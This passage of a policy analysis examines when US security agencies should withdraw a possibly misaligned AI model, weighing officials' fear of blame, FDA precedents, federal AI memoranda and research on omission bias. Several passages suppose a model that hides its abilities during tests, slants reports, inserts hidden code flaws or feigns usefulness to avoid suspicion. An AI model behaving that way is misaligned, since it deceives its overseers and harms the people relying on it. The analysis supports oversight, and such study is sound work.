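Defenders of the administration's policy can point to NSPM-11, the White House memorandum signed in June. The White House called for standard test methods and, if Congress provides the money, a national security test range for AI. In the commentaries by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen wrote that the government treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, and that its standard means a system should be "severable the moment it goes wrong." However, the memorandum dropped its predecessor's requirements for several layers of review before deployment (Small Wars Journal, 2026) and named no office to carry out the assurance work (Kane and Chaudhry). The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations, including one to address the staff shortage, but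 its AI office told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganization. For now, the staffing figures are better evidence than the plans of what the department can test.

Testing can also protect a model's benefits. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model and then avoid using it if nobody has worked out how it fails. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar point, telling Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI.

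### Unverified replacements

Replacing a suspect model with one that is just as likely to be misaligned achieves little. Let q be the probability that the substitute is misaligned, D the harm that either model would do if misaligned, and L what the agency loses by switching. Withdrawal is then worthwhile only when the first model's probability of misalignment exceeds q + L/D. Suppose L is 1 percent of D and the substitute came out last month. If the agency puts q at 3 percent because it knows so little about the new model, the threshold is 4 percent, compared with 1 percent if q were zero. An agency could therefore be right to keep a model that it has watched for two years.

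The Pentagon doesn't apply this reasoning to upgrades. Its strategy calls for new models within a month of release, and each is unverified too. Hegseth confirmed plans to adopt Grok despite a global backlash over sexualized images users had made with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026). On May 1, after the dispute with Anthropic, the department went from one frontier AI vendor cleared for its most highly classified networks to eight. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that it had not matched the expansion with more evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity. If the department accepts unverified models to gain performance or to get out of a contract dispute, it can't easily reject an unverified replacement for a model that may be dangerous.

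The January strategy does lower L in one way, by requiring modular designs that let staff replace one component without rebuilding the whole system. Models from different developers might also check one another's work. This would help less if the models had similar training or if one had been trained on another's answers, because both could then have the same flaw, and evidence against the first model would also be some evidence against its replacement.

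The substitute doesn't have to be another frontier model. Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner AI sells small models trained for military work, said the armed forces should use those instead, The Western Journal reports. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a small model also needs testing. Better procedures can sometimes recover part of the loss. In MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), Keith Alexander, who once led the agency, recalled that intercepted intelligence in Iraq used to take 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to locate targets. Years before frontier models existed, operational staff and engineers redesigned the process and, by his account, cut the delay to about one minute.

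### Planted doubts

If a rumor were enough to remove a model, an enemy could get one withdrawn by spreading false claims about it. A foreign intelligence service might publish a fake study or invent a whistleblower. A rival company might pay for misleading tests, and it has more reason to do so when eight vendors are competing for the same work. The rule in NSPM-11 against outsiders disabling a system would not prevent this, because these tactics require no technical access.

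These examples are hypothetical, but the danger is plausible enough for officials to ask where a warning came from. They don't need to raise the threshold for all warnings to do that. An enemy would spread the rumor whether or not the model was misaligned, so the rumor is very weak evidence of misalignment. A result that independent testers can reproduce on the agency's own copy of the model deserves much more weight.

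Warnings from a model's developer are harder to judge. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a student debate in which some participants argued that no other military technology gives its supplier a veto over its use. Someone who holds that view may suspect that a safety warning is an attempt to regain control. But a developer usually stands to lose business by warning a customer about its own product, which makes the warning more credible, unless the two are already disputing how the customer may use the product.

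Too much suspicion of warnings also carries a risk, because a foreign service that had tampered with a model would want the agency to dismiss every warning as enemy propaganda.

### The race with China

An agency that gives up a tool must also consider opponents who keep theirs. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, acknowledged that new technology has risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, John Sherman, took a similar position in 2023, answering "No" to calls for a six-month pause (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). Both men were talking about the pace of AI development in general. Applied to withdrawal, their argument is that China will keep using its models even if Washington doubts its own.

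China's tools may also be quite similar. Witnesses have told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that China is rapidly closing the gap in AI. Elbaum (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can also train their own models to imitate the public frontier models the Pentagon uses, without breaking into any military network. If the Pentagon withdrew a model, an opponent might still benefit from an imitation of it.

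Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Most of the ten defense and cybersecurity experts consulted for *Is America Winning The AI Race?* (Svab, 2026) thought the situation was serious but less apocalyptic than that. Losing one model is also very different from losing the whole contest. A department with eight vendors can drop one without disarming, so estimating L from the national stakes greatly overstates it for most withdrawals.

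The race argument also assumes that the model works for its owner. Suppose a misaligned model provides no real benefit, because its reports are slanted or its code has hidden flaws. Withdrawal then costs L only if the model is sound, which has probability 1 − p. The public is better off with withdrawal when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × L, which gives

p > L/(L + D)

With L at 10 and D at 100, the threshold falls only slightly, from 10 percent to about 9. The difference is much larger when the stakes are very high. If L is 100, the original formula rules out withdrawal, while this one sets the threshold at 50 percent. Even if L is 1,000, the threshold is 91 percent, which strong evidence could still meet. A misaligned model would probably still do some useful work, if only to avoid suspicion, so the right threshold is somewhere between the two formulas.

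A model's ordinary mistakes can also work against its owner. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a US intelligence report from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, which claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, received a wrong answer, and then used AI again to write the report. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, US forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air before officials realized that the threat wasn't real. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project blamed the way the analyst used the chatbot, which wasn't designed for targeting. That is a fair defense of the specialized tools. The New Republic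 also noted that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one of the government's own. The Pentagon's push for AI may therefore not be why the analyst had it, but in either case its wrong answer could have started a fight with China.

### Estimates of the loss and the harm

The people who estimate L are usually those who build or use the tool. They know the work best, and an outsider would struggle to say what the NSA would lose without Mythos. But they tend to measure what is easy to count. MeriTalk reported that the Army captain whose team built an AI agent for the 101st Airborne Division said another of its tools cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Estimating L would require finding out what goes wrong when the report takes 20 minutes again.

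The military has overrated new technology before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that destroying a target took only one laser-guided bomb. Abou-Elias and Hartung's *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* cites the GAO's finding that the coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. An estimate of L that is five times too high makes the threshold five times too high, even if nobody is thinking about blame.

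The January strategy could build this error into the department's decisions. It directs officials to choose which AI capabilities to fund and which to retire mainly by measuring usage and mission impact. A misaligned model that was popular and did most of its work well could score highly on both measures. Abou-Elias and Hartung complain that the department measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance, which is slightly overstated because mission impact is a kind of performance.

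Estimates of D vary even more. If D were 10,000 instead of 100, an L of 10 would justify a threshold of only 0.1 percent. That is below the starting estimate of 0.5 percent, so the agency should withdraw the model without waiting for new evidence. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies almost directly to Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment, arguing that partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic. Both arguments are about AI much more capable than people, so they don't show that a model now summarizing cables could do harm on that scale.

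Defenders of a high threshold also argue that one agency's withdrawal might prevent only 1 percent of the harm if companies and other governments keep using the same model. If the total harm is 10,000, D should then be 100, the harm that withdrawal would prevent, and the threshold returns to 10 percent. This argument is weaker if the agency's copy can reach secrets, weapons or networks that no other copy can, because that copy could then account for much of the danger.

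## The case that the balance of blame can be changed

An official who withdraws a working AI model may have more to fear than one who keeps it, but drug regulators have long had more to fear from allowing a product than from holding it back. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a dangerous drug, there are identifiable victims and a signed decision. If it takes two extra years to approve a good drug, some patients die in the meantime, and their families seldom learn that a treatment was under review. Fear of blame therefore makes drug regulators ask for more evidence before approving a drug, whereas it makes security officials ask for more before withdrawing a model. If that is right, an agency could change which way its officials err by changing what it holds them accountable for.

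### How drug regulators came to answer for delay

Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative on sale in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it without better safety data, although the company that wanted to sell it kept pressing her. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, and Congress tightened the drug laws the same year.

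Kelsey's medal shows that an official can get credit for averting a disaster. Americans could see what she had prevented because other countries had allowed the drug. A security official who withdrew a model might earn similar credit if an ally kept the same model and was harmed by it, but probably not if everyone withdrew it at the same time.

Few later reviewers could point to such a clear comparison. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count. A reviewer who wanted to avoid criticism therefore had good reason to ask for another study before approving a drug.

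AIDS changed this in the late 1980s. Many patients were young, knew that experimental drugs existed, and expected to die before the usual trials ended. The protest group ACT UP formed in New York in 1987, and on October 11, 1988, about a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some held cardboard tombstones on which they blamed the agency for patients' deaths. Activists also studied how trials work and argued with government scientists about how to run them better.

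The FDA had begun to loosen its rules in 1987, when it gave patients with life-threatening illnesses easier access to experimental drugs outside trials. In October 1988 it published procedures that could shorten the testing of drugs for such illnesses. In 1992 it added accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a change in a blood test, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail.

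The activists weren't the only cause, since drug companies and the Reagan administration also wanted faster approvals and some changes were under way before the demonstration. But the protests let the public see the victims of delay, who had always existed. FDA officials now faced public blame for drugs they had not approved, which had rarely happened to their predecessors.

Withdrawing a drug from people who already take it can be harder than refusing to approve it. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer. Later trials did not show that it helped patients live longer, and the agency revoked the approval for that use in 2011, after a hearing at which women who believed the drug was keeping them alive pleaded for it. An official deciding whether to withdraw a popular AI model is in a similar position, because the people who value the model will speak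 up, while those it may be harming don't know they are affected.

The FDA has also taken blame for leaving a drug on sale. Heart attacks are common, so doctors would seldom have suspected the painkiller Vioxx when a patient had one. The danger became clear when a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004. Within weeks an FDA scientist told a Senate committee that the agency had failed to protect the public, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on the market.

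The harm from Vioxx looked like ordinary bad luck until someone made a comparison. An intelligence agency could make a similar comparison by having analysts read a random sample of intercepted messages without the model's help. If the model kept leaving out relevant messages that had something in common, the agency would have evidence that it could not get by studying failed investigations one at a time. The sample would have to be large if the omissions were rare.

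The comparison with medicine has limits. AIDS patients knew they were ill and which agency was making them wait, but people harmed by a doubtful model may not know it exists, and secrecy rules may prevent anyone from telling them. Someone inside the government would therefore have to do much of the work that ACT UP did in public.

### Written warnings and signed decisions

An official who keeps a tool will find it harder to escape blame if a written warning is on file, the official accepted the risk by name, and an inquiry later asks who knew. All three conditions were present in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets, had written a memo warning that a failed seal could kill the crew. The night before the launch, he and other engineers advised against flying in the cold. Their managers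 overruled them, and one manager signed the recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission then worked out who had known about the seals, and because the memo was on file, nobody could credibly call the accident unforeseeable.

But Challenger was lost on live television, so an inquiry was certain. A memo about slow, hidden harm might never be found, because nobody would have a reason to look for it.

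A warning also has less effect if it goes to twenty people and none of them has to answer it, because each can assume that someone else is dealing with it. US civilian agencies already have a rule meant to prevent this. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, requires an agency to assess the likely effects of an important AI system before deploying it. The memorandum comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and run their programs. A reviewer who took no part in developing the system looks for gaps and concerns in the assessment. The agency must show the reviewer's comments to the person who accepts the risk, and that person signs. An investigator could later see from the file both the warning and who accepted the risk.

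The balance of blame also depends on what the signed document covers. An authorizing official's signature mostly concerns information security, so if harm from misalignment came to light, the official could truthfully say that nobody had asked about it. Adding a sentence to the form about the model's possible hidden aims would remove that excuse, even if the only truthful entry were that no available test can rule them out.

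### Remedies and the terms they change

In the earlier example, an official expected 80 percent of the blame for a mission loss after withdrawing a model (a = 0.8) and 2 percent of the blame for harm after keeping it (k = 0.02). The official would withdraw the model only if the probability of dangerous misalignment exceeded 40 percent, compared with a threshold of 1 percent for the public. The table shows how far each remedy might lower the official's threshold if the agency adopted only that remedy. The new values are invented, like the old ones.

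| Remedy | Change in the example | Official's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Signed decision to keep, with better records and monitoring | k rises from 0.02 to 0.2 | 4% |
| Trigger fixed in advance, or decision by an outside body | a falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | 10% |
| Tested fallback, or partial withdrawal | L falls from 1 to 0.25 | 10% |
| Permission that lapses unless renewed | a falls to 0.4 and k rises to 0.08 | 5% |

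**Signed decisions.** Raising k to 0.2 cuts the evidence needed from a likelihood ratio of about 133 to about 8, but an official's signature alone couldn't raise k that far. The original k of 0.02 was the product of a 40 percent chance that anyone noticed the harm, a 25 percent chance that investigators traced it to the model, and the official's one-fifth share of the blame. If a signature raises that share to four-fifths, k reaches 0.08 and the threshold falls to 10 percent. Better records might double the chance of tracing the harm, which would lower the threshold to 5 percent. k would reach 0.2, and the threshold 4 percent, only if people also noticed the harm half of the time.

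The Pentagon has begun to keep some of the necessary records. Since September 8, 2026, its software teams have had to record which AI models and versions they use to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a model turned out to insert hidden flaws, investigators could look up which programs it had helped write or test. The instruction also makes developers fully accountable for the code, whether or not AI wrote it. It covers only software, so the records would not show which intelligence reports a suspect model had shaped.

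Records and signatures do little when a model conceals its effects so well that nobody notices the harm. An agency could address this by judging decisions instead of outcomes. For example, an inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, could review one in five decisions to keep a model after a serious warning and name officials who had ignored good evidence. Those officials would face some blame even if the harm never surfaced.

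An agency can also decide what would trigger a suspension before it suspects any particular model. It might agree in January to suspend any model that two independent teams catch hiding its abilities during tests. If that happens in June, the official who suspends the model is applying a rule that colleagues accepted when no mission was at stake, so those colleagues share the responsibility.

The most detailed plan of this kind is for AI developers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that they set thresholds in advance for restricting models already in use. In one of its examples, evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen triggers an emergency meeting. The company then lets only safety-critical customers keep using the model and moves everyone else to an older one until it has fixed the problem. This makes sense when the danger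 comes from malicious users, but much less if the model itself has dangerous aims, because the safety-critical customers who keep it may be those it can harm most.

A trigger can protect the official who keeps a model as well as the official who withdraws it. If harm comes to light and nothing had set off the trigger, the official can point to this in defense, so k falls as well. If the trigger halved both a and k, the blame ratio would stay at 40 and the official would be just as reluctant to withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to be able to act on other evidence even when a model has not crossed a threshold. An agency could go further and require its officials to explain in writing why they did not act on such evidence.

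Outside bodies can share responsibility for a pause, as they do in vaccine trials. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each paused COVID-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. As O'Brien and colleagues describe the process, the doctor running the study reports the illness to the company, which informs the FDA and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. No single scientist has to choose between possibly endangering participants and delaying a vaccine that millions of people are waiting for. The process can be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

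An outside body would also fear blame. A board that was blamed for harm from AI but hardly ever for failed missions would be in the drug regulator's old position. With a at 0.1 and k at 0.2, for example, its threshold would be 0.5 percent. This equals the starting estimate in the example, so the slightest evidence against any model would be enough for the board to withdraw it. A board that included people responsible for missions would be less likely to withdraw a model on such slight evidence.

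Agencies could also let more people pause a model. On Toyota's production line, any worker can stop production by pulling a cord, and Amazon's customer service agents can pull a product after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that AI developers consider sharing authority similarly. In an intelligence agency, an analyst who noticed strange omissions might be able to suspend a model for one type of task until a supervisor had investigated. The agency would have to protect analysts from punishment for honest mistakes, or none would use the power.

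If several agencies paused a model together, no official would stand out as the one who gave it up. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such an arrangement for AI companies. When one company's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that company pauses work on it, the others pause work on similar models, and nobody resumes until safety precautions are in place. The proposal has several versions, including one in which a single auditor tests every company's models and notifies them all of a failure, and another in which the law requires tests and pauses.

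Alaga and Schuett left open where to set the threshold. They wanted it very high because pausing is so disruptive, but they also wanted to avoid missing dangerous models. Misaligned aims make that choice harder, because testing may reveal a model's ability to design a weapon but miss aims that the model hides. A joint pause would also raise L if each agency had planned to rely on another agency's copy of the model.

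**Fallbacks and partial withdrawal.** An official who knows that the agency can manage without a model has less to fear from withdrawing it. *Deployment corrections* lists an earlier version of the model, ordinary software and human operators among the fallbacks for safety-critical customers, and says contracts should require customers to have fallback plans. It also describes restrictions short of a shutdown, such as limiting how often people use a model, cutting it off from other software, or letting it answer questions but not carry out tasks.

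These steps assume the developer controls access, but US policy no longer lets a company restrict a mission system without the government's approval. A security agency therefore needs to be able to apply the restrictions itself, preferably with software it has tested before an emergency.

A fallback that is planned but never practised may not reduce L much. An agency could rehearse by working without the model one day a month, which would lose about a thirtieth of what a full withdrawal would lose in that month. Staff would keep their skills, and managers would learn which tasks suffer and get an estimate of L that didn't come only from the people who built the model. During a war, commanders might reasonably refuse to rehearse on live operations, but they could use old data instead.

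Planning for withdrawal is easiest soon after a model enters service. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days. Few customers had built anything on them by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies would be less willing to pull a model once many other products relied on it. They also warn that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, keeping AI out may be safer than relying on a fallback.

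Under ordinary permission to operate, a model may stay in service until somebody orders its removal. An agency could instead make the permission expire after six months if a warning about the model is still unresolved. Someone would then have to sign a new justification to keep the model, and nobody would have to order its withdrawal. This should increase the blame for keeping the model. It should also reduce the blame for losing it, if people judge an official who lets a permission lapse less harshly than one who cancels it.

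An official who has to renew 40 permissions in an afternoon will stop reading them, which is a good reason to limit the rule to models with serious warnings. A permission could also expire in the middle of an operation. A single extension of a few weeks, with a signed reason, would deal with that, as long as it couldn't be repeated indefinitely.

### The rules that exist

The US government has put several of these ideas into practice, but mostly outside its security agencies. In 2024 the Biden administration's Office of Management and Budget issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using AI that did not comply unless they had an extension or a waiver. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21,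 which kept many of the same practices.

M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to document that they test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards and train the people who operate them. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, so an agency that does nothing is supposed to lose the system.

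An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The officer cannot delegate this responsibility. The agency must normally publish a summary. The yearly certification matters because the exception for critical operations is aimed at cases of high mission need, where unequal blame has the most effect.

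The deadline passed in April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 90 high-impact uses in service and had retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage of development. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had published no update.

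Some agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying AI tools as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. These decisions may have been correct, since a records tool might not make any important decisions. But reclassifying a tool takes less effort than testing it and attracts less attention than a waiver.

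FedScoop found very few waivers. One was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The tool looks for lessons from past work and may be harmless, and the Energy Department had classified it as not high-impact. But the department waived the independent review, the step most likely to put a warning on file. A waiver can therefore keep a review from producing the evidence that would later make someone answerable for keeping a tool.

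The deadline led agencies to stop using some tools without a scandal. However, none of the examples involved suspected misalignment, and withdrawing these tools probably threatened no military operation, so the examples are weak evidence of what a general would do with a model that finds targets.

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence and weapons systems. Its rules for high-impact AI do not bind the intelligence agencies, although OMB encourages them to follow the rules. M-25-21 may cover some of the Pentagon's routine administrative software, but it does not cover a model inside a targeting system.

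NSPM-11, President Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, could narrow this gap. It required a policy for AI in national security systems by September 3, 2026. The policy was to include reporting requirements and be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other agencies, such as M-25-21. If its writers copied the duty to stop using non-compliant AI from those rules, security agencies would have to justify keeping a non-compliant model. Little would change if the writers considered that duty inappropriate for wartime. A classified annex was due at the same time, so outsiders may never see some of the rules.

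Commentators disagree about the direction the memorandum takes. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of supporting civil liberties in words only. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a more careful approach than the administration first took. Horowitz, in a commentary paired with one by Nguyen, finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than change. He also warns that accountability works only if those enforcing the rules respect institutional checks.

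The memorandum already requires agencies to justify keeping some tools, because an agency needs a temporary exception to go on using a company that has repeatedly broken its policies. An agency does not need an exception to keep a tool just because its test results are alarming.

The text also defines "AI incident response", which covers finding and repairing failures in AI systems, but the public part of the memorandum never uses the term again. The definition refers to degraded performance and to lost or leaked data, so a misaligned model that performed well and leaked nothing might not count as an incident.

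### Waivers, access and missing paperwork

Critics expect these remedies to fail when a mission is at stake. An official who has promised to suspend a model after a failed test will ask for a waiver if the test fails during a war, and superiors will probably grant it. Some rules make waivers very easy to grant. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that a directive in effect since September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver has no expiry date and needs no independent review or notice to Congress.

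Supporters can accept that officials will sometimes need waivers, because an army that loses its only warning system during an attack shouldn't have to wait for a committee. A permanent, secret waiver mainly protects the person who signs it. But if the waiver names that person, states the evidence against the model and expires after a month, it will be one of the first documents an investigator asks for, so granting it raises k.

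Good waiver rules can still fail if officials avoid them by reclassifying a tool as not high-impact. M-25-21 partly guards against this. For certain uses, an agency must assume that AI is high-impact unless an official explains in writing why it is not, and the chief AI officer can reverse that finding at any time. But both officials work for the agency that wants the tool. A reviewer from another agency would have less to gain from finding that it is not high-impact.

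Outside reviewers may not be able to see what they are supposed to judge. The model may run on a secret network and handle reports that only a few hundred people can read. Alaga and Schuett suggested giving an outside party the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings at AI companies. A spy agency would resist such rights much more strongly than a company would, partly for good reasons, since every extra person with access could leak something.

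Reviewers with security clearances could overcome part of this problem. To test whether a model hides its abilities, they would need a copy of it and realistic tasks, but not the agency's sources. They would need access to real records only to find out what the model had done in service.

The NSA is one outside body that might order a model's withdrawal. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the NSA director's role as national manager for the cybersecurity of national security systems. Norris writes in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* that the NSA can issue emergency directives across the government. If the NSA's lawyers treated a misaligned model as a cybersecurity threat, an order from the agency could spare an Army official from deciding alone. But the NSA also relies on AI models, and someone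 else would need to judge those.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that officials will stop people from creating warnings. If a memo can end a career, a cautious manager will ask staff to raise concerns by telephone, or will never order a test that might produce bad news. The agency would then know less than before, and k would still be low because there would be no warnings on file.

One answer is to make the review compulsory, so that a missing report is evidence against the official. M-25-21 makes an independent review part of the assessment for every high-impact system. Staff could also have a way to report skipped tests. Alaga and Schuett proposed a whistleblower program for AI companies, through which employees could report to a regulator, an ethics board or an internal audit team. In a security agency, an inspector general with the right clearances could receive these reports.

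Reviewers who fear blame may write too many warnings. If they raise serious concerns about every misaligned model and 90% of sound ones, a concern has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, and the official learns almost nothing from it. Officials would soon learn to sign off without reading the warnings, and after a disaster every reviewer could point to the one they wrote. An agency can discourage this by making reviewers state how likely they think misalignment is and by tracking how often they call for a withdrawal. A reviewer who gives the same answer about every model would then also have to explain why.

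## What experiments and surveys show about blame and official decisions

Making officials answer for the models they keep will help only if blame affects what they decide. Psychologists have tested whether it does by using hypothetical decisions about drugs and vaccines, political scientists have studied election results, and management researchers have asked civil servants about their own choices. Much of this evidence supports the argument about unequal blame, but it comes from people who have never decided whether a security agency should give up an AI model.

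### Drugs already on the market

*Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) reports the experiment closest to the argument. Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. The researchers varied whether the drug was already on sale, its expected benefits, its risk of side effects, and whether participants felt accountable for their decisions.

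Participants accepted a drug more readily if it had greater benefits or smaller risks. They were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale, and when they felt accountable. If a drug not yet on sale had a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more lives than it took.

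Tetlock and Boettger thought that the wish to avoid blame and loss aversion (the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain) reinforced each other. They expected both to matter when an accountable person could change the status quo in a way that hurt an identifiable group.

Withdrawing an AI model fits that description, because the soldiers who lose its warnings are an identifiable group. An official might therefore tolerate a risk in a model already in service that would have stopped its adoption a year earlier. Putting off the decision would also keep the model running, whereas in the experiment delay kept a drug from patients.

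This is still an inference, because the findings about delaying decisions or passing them to others concern new drugs, not the removal of old ones. Accountable participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so their delays may not have been purely self-protective. Tetlock and Boettger warned that a choice can look irrational under one ethical or political outlook and reasonable under another.

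*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) attributes the FDA's caution about approving drugs to a similar mix of bias and fear of blame.

In a role-playing exercise called the Panalba case, participants act as the managers of a company that sells a dangerous drug. In one series of trials, none of 57 groups was willing to take the drug off the market, and 79 percent took steps to stop anyone else from removing it. When people were asked about that decision in a questionnaire, 97 percent called it irresponsible. The players were doing what they thought a manager's job required, so the exercise is better evidence about the influence of roles than about blame. A program leader whose job is to deploy AI quickly has a similar reason to keep a doubtful model.

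### Causing harm and allowing it

Many people judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, studied it in four experiments with 28 to 53 people each, mostly students.

The first experiment asked participants to imagine a disease that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent all of those deaths but kill some children through side effects. Vaccination would save lives overall if the vaccine killed fewer than 10 per 10,000. When asked for the highest risk the government should accept in a compulsory program, 23 percent of participants said zero, 57 percent gave a number from 1 to 8, and only 9 percent said 9 or 10.

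The answers changed when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. Then 47 percent accepted 9 deaths. Many of them had apparently objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived. Withdrawing an AI model raises the same difficulty, because the people who die after a missed warning may not be the people a misaligned model would have harmed.

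On average, participants in the second experiment would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000 children, and they gave nearly the same figure when asked about a law for all children. They treated one death from the vaccine as about as bad as 1.8 deaths from the flu. In a pilot study, people often mentioned responsibility when explaining such choices. One wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine."

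The ratio depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In the fourth experiment, 40 people wrote down how many flu deaths it would take before they would vaccinate. If the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000, their average answer was 2,584 flu deaths, or 258 for each vaccine death. If the vaccine killed 1,000 in 100,000, the ratio was about 11. A few huge answers can inflate these averages, so none of the ratios is a reliable measure of unequal blame.

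The official in the earlier example had a blame ratio of 40, the product of two factors. A factor of 4 came from the official's share of the blame once everyone knew what had happened, which was 80 percent after withdrawing the model and 20 percent after keeping it. The larger factor, 10, came from the small chance that anyone would notice harm from the model and trace it. People in the vaccine experiments always knew what had killed the child, so their answers bear only on the factor of 4. If the true figure were 1.8, the blame ratio would fall to 18 and the official's withdrawal threshold would fall from 40 to 18 percent, while the public's would still be 1 percent. Hidden harm could therefore keep a doubtful model in service even if people had only a mild bias against action.

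Missing information also discouraged people from acting. In another version of the question, Ritov and Baron told the same participants that 100 of every 10,000 children were vulnerable to the vaccine, but that no test could identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, yet the average death rate they would accept for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4. When the unidentifiable children were vulnerable to the flu instead, the average did not change. In a further experiment with 30 students, 18 became less willing to vaccinate and 3 more willing when an unidentifiable group was at risk from the vaccine. When the group was at risk from the flu, 8 became less willing and 10 more willing.

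Security officials may not know which operations would suffer without a model, and they cannot know whether it is misaligned. If they react as the students did, they will be reluctant to withdraw the model when the effects are uncertain, but uncertainty about its aims will do little to stop them keeping it. Practising without the model may then influence them more than telling them it is unverified, because practice would show them what a withdrawal would involve.

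Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenged the view that the vaccine studies reveal a bias. Parents may also have other reasons for refusing a vaccine. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would. One difference between them and the other respondents was that they were more likely to think vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. A parent who believes this is choosing what seems the safer option, just as an official who keeps a model may sincerely believe that the mission would fail without it.

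### Whether keeping a model counts as doing nothing

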